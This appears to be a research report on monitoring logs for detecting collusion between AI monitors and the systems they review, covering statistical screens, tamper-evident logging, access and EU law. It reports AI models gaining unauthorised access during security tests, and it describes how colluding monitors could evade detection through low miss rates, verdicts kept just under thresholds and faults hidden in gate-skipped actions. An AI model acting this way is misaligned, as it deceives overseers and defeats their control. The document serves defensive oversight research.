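| Changes | The date of every change to a model, prompt or incentive | Ruling out an innocent cause for a sudden rise in misses |
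| Screening history | Every test the operator ran, and any use of the results in training | Corrections for repeated testing, and keeping some screens out of training |

Deployment logs must record the monitor's raw scores because a log of flags alone would look the same for a monitor that scores faults just below the threshold and for one with a blind spot that scores them near zero.

The operator should grade each case's difficulty before the review. Anyone who already knows that a monitor missed a case will be inclined to call it hard, which would excuse a miss that the test is meant to count.

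Logs must record each item's chance of being rechecked. Without it, recheck results are easy to misread, because operators usually recheck a monitor and the system it oversees more often if they already suspect that pair. Suppose two pairs each let 20 faults through, and the operator rechecks half of what the first pair passed and a tenth of what the second passed. The operator will find about ten faults from the first pair and two from the second, although they performed equally well. Dividing each count by the chance of a recheck corrects for this and gives an estimate of about 20 faults for both pairs.

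A model's ancestry includes its base model and any other model whose output was used to train it. An operator that rents a closed model may be unable to learn its ancestry, but can at least record the version the provider reports and the model's scores on a fixed set of test items. A change in those scores may reveal an unannounced update.

### Records that nobody thought suspicious

A 2026 case illustrates why an operator should keep records of unflagged work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three such incidents in July. It found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Those transcripts turned up in August, while Anthropic was gathering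 material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other incidents of similar or worse severity. None of this involved collusion between a monitor and another system, but Anthropic could widen its search only because it had kept records that had seemed unimportant. The search also relied on Claude to review Claude's work, so confidence in the result depends partly on trust in Claude as a reviewer.

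### How many planted cases a pair needs

The seven-miss rule works on a single month of data because it targets colluders who miss 30% or 40% of planted cases. More careful colluders might miss only 20%. To find out how many cases the operator needs to tell them from honest monitors, let *p*₀ be the honest miss rate and *p*₁ the colluding one. The approximate number is

*n* = [(*z*₁√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]².

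The value of *z*₁ depends on the false-alarm rate. For the limit of 0.0025 per pair it is 2.807, the point that a standard normal variable exceeds 0.25% of the time. The value of *z*₂ depends on the power, and for 80% it is 0.842. With miss rates of 10% and 20%, this gives

*n* = [(2.807 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) / 0.1]² ≈ 139.

At 20 planted cases a month, the operator needs about seven months of records for each pair. The formula slightly underestimates the number of cases needed because it treats the number of misses as normally distributed. With exact binomial probabilities, 160 cases are enough. The operator would flag a pair with 28 or more misses, which gives a false-alarm rate of just under 0.25% and a power of 81%.

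The number rises steeply as colluders become more careful. If they miss 15% of cases, the formula gives about 520, or more than two years of records. Few operators will run the same two models unchanged for that long, so counting misses may never expose such a pair.

Planting more cases each month would shorten the wait, but 139 cases for each of 20 pairs is already 2,780, and they need to contain varied faults and resemble real work. Rechecking real submissions instead would be much slower. If 1% of them are faulty and an honest monitor passes 10% of those, only one submission in 1,000 contains a missed fault. The operator would have to recheck about 14,000 submissions per pair to find as many misses as an honest monitor makes on 139 planted cases.

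### What pooling hides

An operator that combines the records of several pairs reaches 139 cases sooner. Whether this helps depends on how many of those pairs collude.

Pooling all four monitors' records on system 5 gives the operator 80 planted cases a month. The operator then runs only five tests, one for each system, so it can allow each a 1% false-alarm rate. If all four monitors miss 20% of the faults under system 5's name, the formula requires about 107 cases, or six weeks of records. But if only one monitor colludes, the pooled miss rate is 12.5%. Detecting that takes about 1,500 cases, or 19 months, compared with seven months for testing the pair by itself.

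Pooling every pair in the deployment is even worse, because one colluding pair with a 20% miss rate would raise the expected monthly total only from 40 misses to 42. Pooling by monitor can hide favouritism completely. For example, a monitor that misses 20% of one system's faults and 7.5% of each of the other four systems' faults averages exactly 10%.

Pooling makes more sense for copies of the same monitor. If seven copies review system 5 and each gets 20 planted cases a month, the operator has 140 cases after one month. Pooling them assumes that the copies behave alike. A copy that keeps its own memory might have learned to be lenient from its own feedback, as Cahyono's agents did, and combining its results with those of the other six would make its misses harder to notice. The log should therefore identify the copy as well as the model. It should also keep each review as a separate record,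 because an operator cannot split a total afterwards.

### Who may write to the log

Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that companies should treat the software that records and displays AI activity as security-critical. Recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs, and current models still seem poor at concealing what they did. But logs are useful against a hostile system only if it cannot tamper with them. Rein recommends treating everything a model outputs, including its reasoning, as untrusted input.

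In the example deployment, the monitored systems write the company's software, which may include the logging software, so a person should approve every change to the logging software. The monitor should not file its own records. Instead, the software that runs the monitor can copy the score straight from its output, and the scheduler can record which monitor got the item.

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) uses an append-only log in an isolated environment. Agents' actions add entries, but the agents cannot read or change old ones. The paper assumes that this protection works and does not study tampering.

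An operator can also make tampering detectable. A *hash* is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data, and changing the data almost certainly changes the code. The operator calculates a hash for each record from that record and the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = hash(*h*ᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ).

Each day the logging system deposits the latest hash with an outside party. If someone alters Monday's record on Friday, the hashes recomputed from that record onward will no longer match the deposited ones. This method cannot detect a record that was false when written or one that was never written. Comparing the number of records with the scheduler's count would reveal some missing ones.

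The same technique can protect the list of planted cases. The operator deposits a hash of the list before the reviews begin, so that it can later prove it did not relabel cases to clear or condemn a monitor. The operator should add a long random number to the list before hashing it. Otherwise, anyone who saw the hash could work out the list by trying every possibility, since a batch of 20 items, each either planted or real, has only about a million possible lists.

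### Who may read it

Public buyers have had to settle a similar question. Wachs and Kertész report that the OECD advises buyers not to publish losing bids or the names of losing bidders, because colluding firms can use this information. A firm that has agreed to lose might secretly bid low to win the contract. If the buyer publishes every bid, the other colluding firms can see which firm broke the agreement and punish it.

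A monitoring log could help colluders in the same way. A system that could read the scores would learn which monitor passes its faulty work, and a monitor could check whether its partner was being lenient in return. Even without a prior arrangement, both could learn leniency from the outcomes of past reviews. Neither model should therefore be able to read the log, including through shared memory or summaries. A company may also use old reviews to train its next monitor, and it is easy to overlook that this exposes the log's contents.

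Keeping logs secret also excludes outsiders who could find problems. Wachs and Kertész describe the lack of public bid data as a major obstacle to research on bid rigging, although the responsible authorities can still access the data. An operator could similarly keep the log private but share it in confidence with an outside evaluator.

Access is harder to arrange when the monitor and the monitored system belong to different organisations. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes deployments that one organisation governs from those that several organisations share under common rules. In a shared deployment, no organisation can control every agent. One might hold the monitor's scores and another the system's version history, so neither could complete the table alone. They would have to agree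 before deployment on what to log and who would hold it.

### Storage and privacy

Most of these fields need little storage. If the scores and other details of a review take up 2 kilobytes, 100,000 reviews need 200 megabytes. Transcripts of the reviewed work take more space. A transcript of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) is about 200 kilobytes of text, so 100,000 transcripts need about 20 gigabytes.

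Activations take far more storage than text. If a model computes 5,000 numbers per token in each layer and each number takes two bytes, storing a single layer for 100,000 transcripts of 50,000 tokens each would require 50 terabytes. An operator with access to the model's internals should keep the text and the exact model version, then recompute activations for the few cases it investigates.

Privacy is a greater concern. Transcripts can contain passwords, customers' data and employees' messages, and a list of missed faults would show an attacker where the company's software is weak. The operator can reduce these risks by replacing people's names with codes and deleting full transcripts sooner than scores. But once it has deleted a transcript, it can no longer give the same item to another monitor, which is the easiest way to check a flagged pair.

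A reasonable compromise is to keep the text of every planted case, all work from pairs under investigation, and a random sample of everything else. Planted cases need not contain personal data. The operator should keep the random sample for at least as long as the slowest test takes, because it may not know which pair to investigate until that test is finished.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some logging, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as systems for hiring or credit assessment. A monitor that checks a company's internal code would usually fall outside this category.

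Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system once it is in use. Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change that period.

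These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the technical standards and the national bodies that would oversee compliance were late.

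Even when the duties apply, an operator could probably meet them and still be unable to run most of the screens. Article 12 states what logging is for but does not specifically require raw suspicion scores, the odds of each assignment or the ancestry of the models. The six-month minimum retention period is also too short for the slower tests. At 20 planted cases a month, it yields 120 cases per pair, which gives only about 63% power to detect a 20% miss rate, compared with 81% after eight months.

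### Logging in current practice

AgentTrace, a logging scheme used by Zhang and colleagues, records three kinds of information about an agent. *Operational* records cover its actions and their outcomes, *cognitive* records cover its reasoning and plans, and *contextual* records cover its exchanges with outside resources. These records would fill in much of the table for the monitored system. An operator would still have to add the fields about the review, such as the monitor's score, the threshold and how the operator assigned the monitor.

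One study tested a method meant to be less expensive than having a language model check every action. A set of simple rules, called a gate, selects risky actions, such as sending data out after reading a sensitive file, and the model reviews only those. Another model improves the rules and the reviewer's instructions by studying earlier mistakes. The tests used 149 recorded runs of workplace tasks, 81 of them unsafe.

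| Method | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs flagged | Reviews per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reviews every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate cut token use by 69% and halved the false-alarm rate, but detected fewer unsafe runs. On a separate set of validation runs, it flagged 24.2% of the safe ones, so the low false-alarm rate may not carry over to other work.

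The gate leaves a gap in the log for anyone screening for collusion, because the reviewer never scores the actions that the gate skips. A monitored system that learned the gate's rules could keep its faulty work among those actions. The operator could also send a random tenth of the skipped actions to the reviewer. That would add about 0.6 reviews per run and bring the total to 2.9, still far below the 8.15 needed to review every action.

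Some of the missed detections came from gaps in the original records. Full review caught ten unsafe runs that the tuned gate missed, and in five of them the gate had skipped the action that revealed the run was unsafe. Two of those actions were mouse clicks. The benchmark had recorded only the number of the item on the page, so the gate could not identify which button the agent had clicked.

Refusals also distort the figures. The reviewer was Claude Sonnet 5.5, and its provider's safety filter sometimes rejected requests to review harmful material. Zhang and colleagues counted each rejection as a detection, which is a cautious policy for a live system. But 14 of the tuned method's 59 detections depended entirely on these rejections, and without them its detection rate could be as low as 55.6%. In one case, a task that involved taking screenshots "silently" triggered the filter. A log that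 recorded refusals as high suspicion scores would credit a monitor with finding faults in material it never assessed.

The reviewer also gave verdicts in words instead of numbers. A run counted as detected after one "malicious" verdict or three "suspicious" ones. A colluding monitor could exploit this rule by stopping at two "suspicious" verdicts, much as Gujarat's auditors reported readings just under the legal limit. The operator could look for an excess of runs with exactly two, but only if the log kept every verdict, not just the final decision.

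### What an outside reviewer could judge

Outsiders have seldom had access to records this detailed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes an appendix on how the company monitors its own staff's use of its models. According to a blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), about half of the tokens from the software that runs Anthropic's agents reach one of the monitors, and people manually review about 50 agent runs a week. The post also mentions that a classifier meant to guard against chemical and biological misuse had an eleven-month gap that Anthropic had not noticed. A log that included unreviewed work should reveal such a gap much sooner.

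Reviewing fifty randomly chosen runs a week covers about 2,600 a year. If one run in 1,000 contained a fault that a monitor had missed, reviewers would find two or three misses a year. That is far too few to compare monitors, although manual review can still help people understand individual cases.

In October, METR's researchers reviewed one section of Anthropic's report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic had concluded. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic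 had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Reading the internal report was enough to correct the public picture of Anthropic's monitoring, but screening for collusion requires individual monitor reviews. Without them, Jurkovic and colleagues could not calculate whether a monitor missed more faults from one system than from another. Anthropic could have vetoed their assessment or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions.

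Access has improved since then. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. The following month, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns the pace of AI research and not monitoring. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

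An evaluator with access to a monitoring log could publish how many pairs it tested, how many planted cases each one had, the false-alarm limit and the number of pairs that failed. These results would be useful without revealing to competitors how the models work or to monitors which cases were planted.

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims about their monitors. One claim is that the monitors cover every internal use of the company's agents, which an evaluator can check only if the log includes unreviewed work. Another is that the monitors would detect an agent that had gone rogue, and planted cases can provide evidence of that. A third is that the monitors are trusted. To test this, the evaluator would need records of whose work each monitor reviewed and how the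 models are related. The evaluator could also write some of the planted cases and keep their labels secret, so that neither the monitors nor the company's staff would know which cases were tests.
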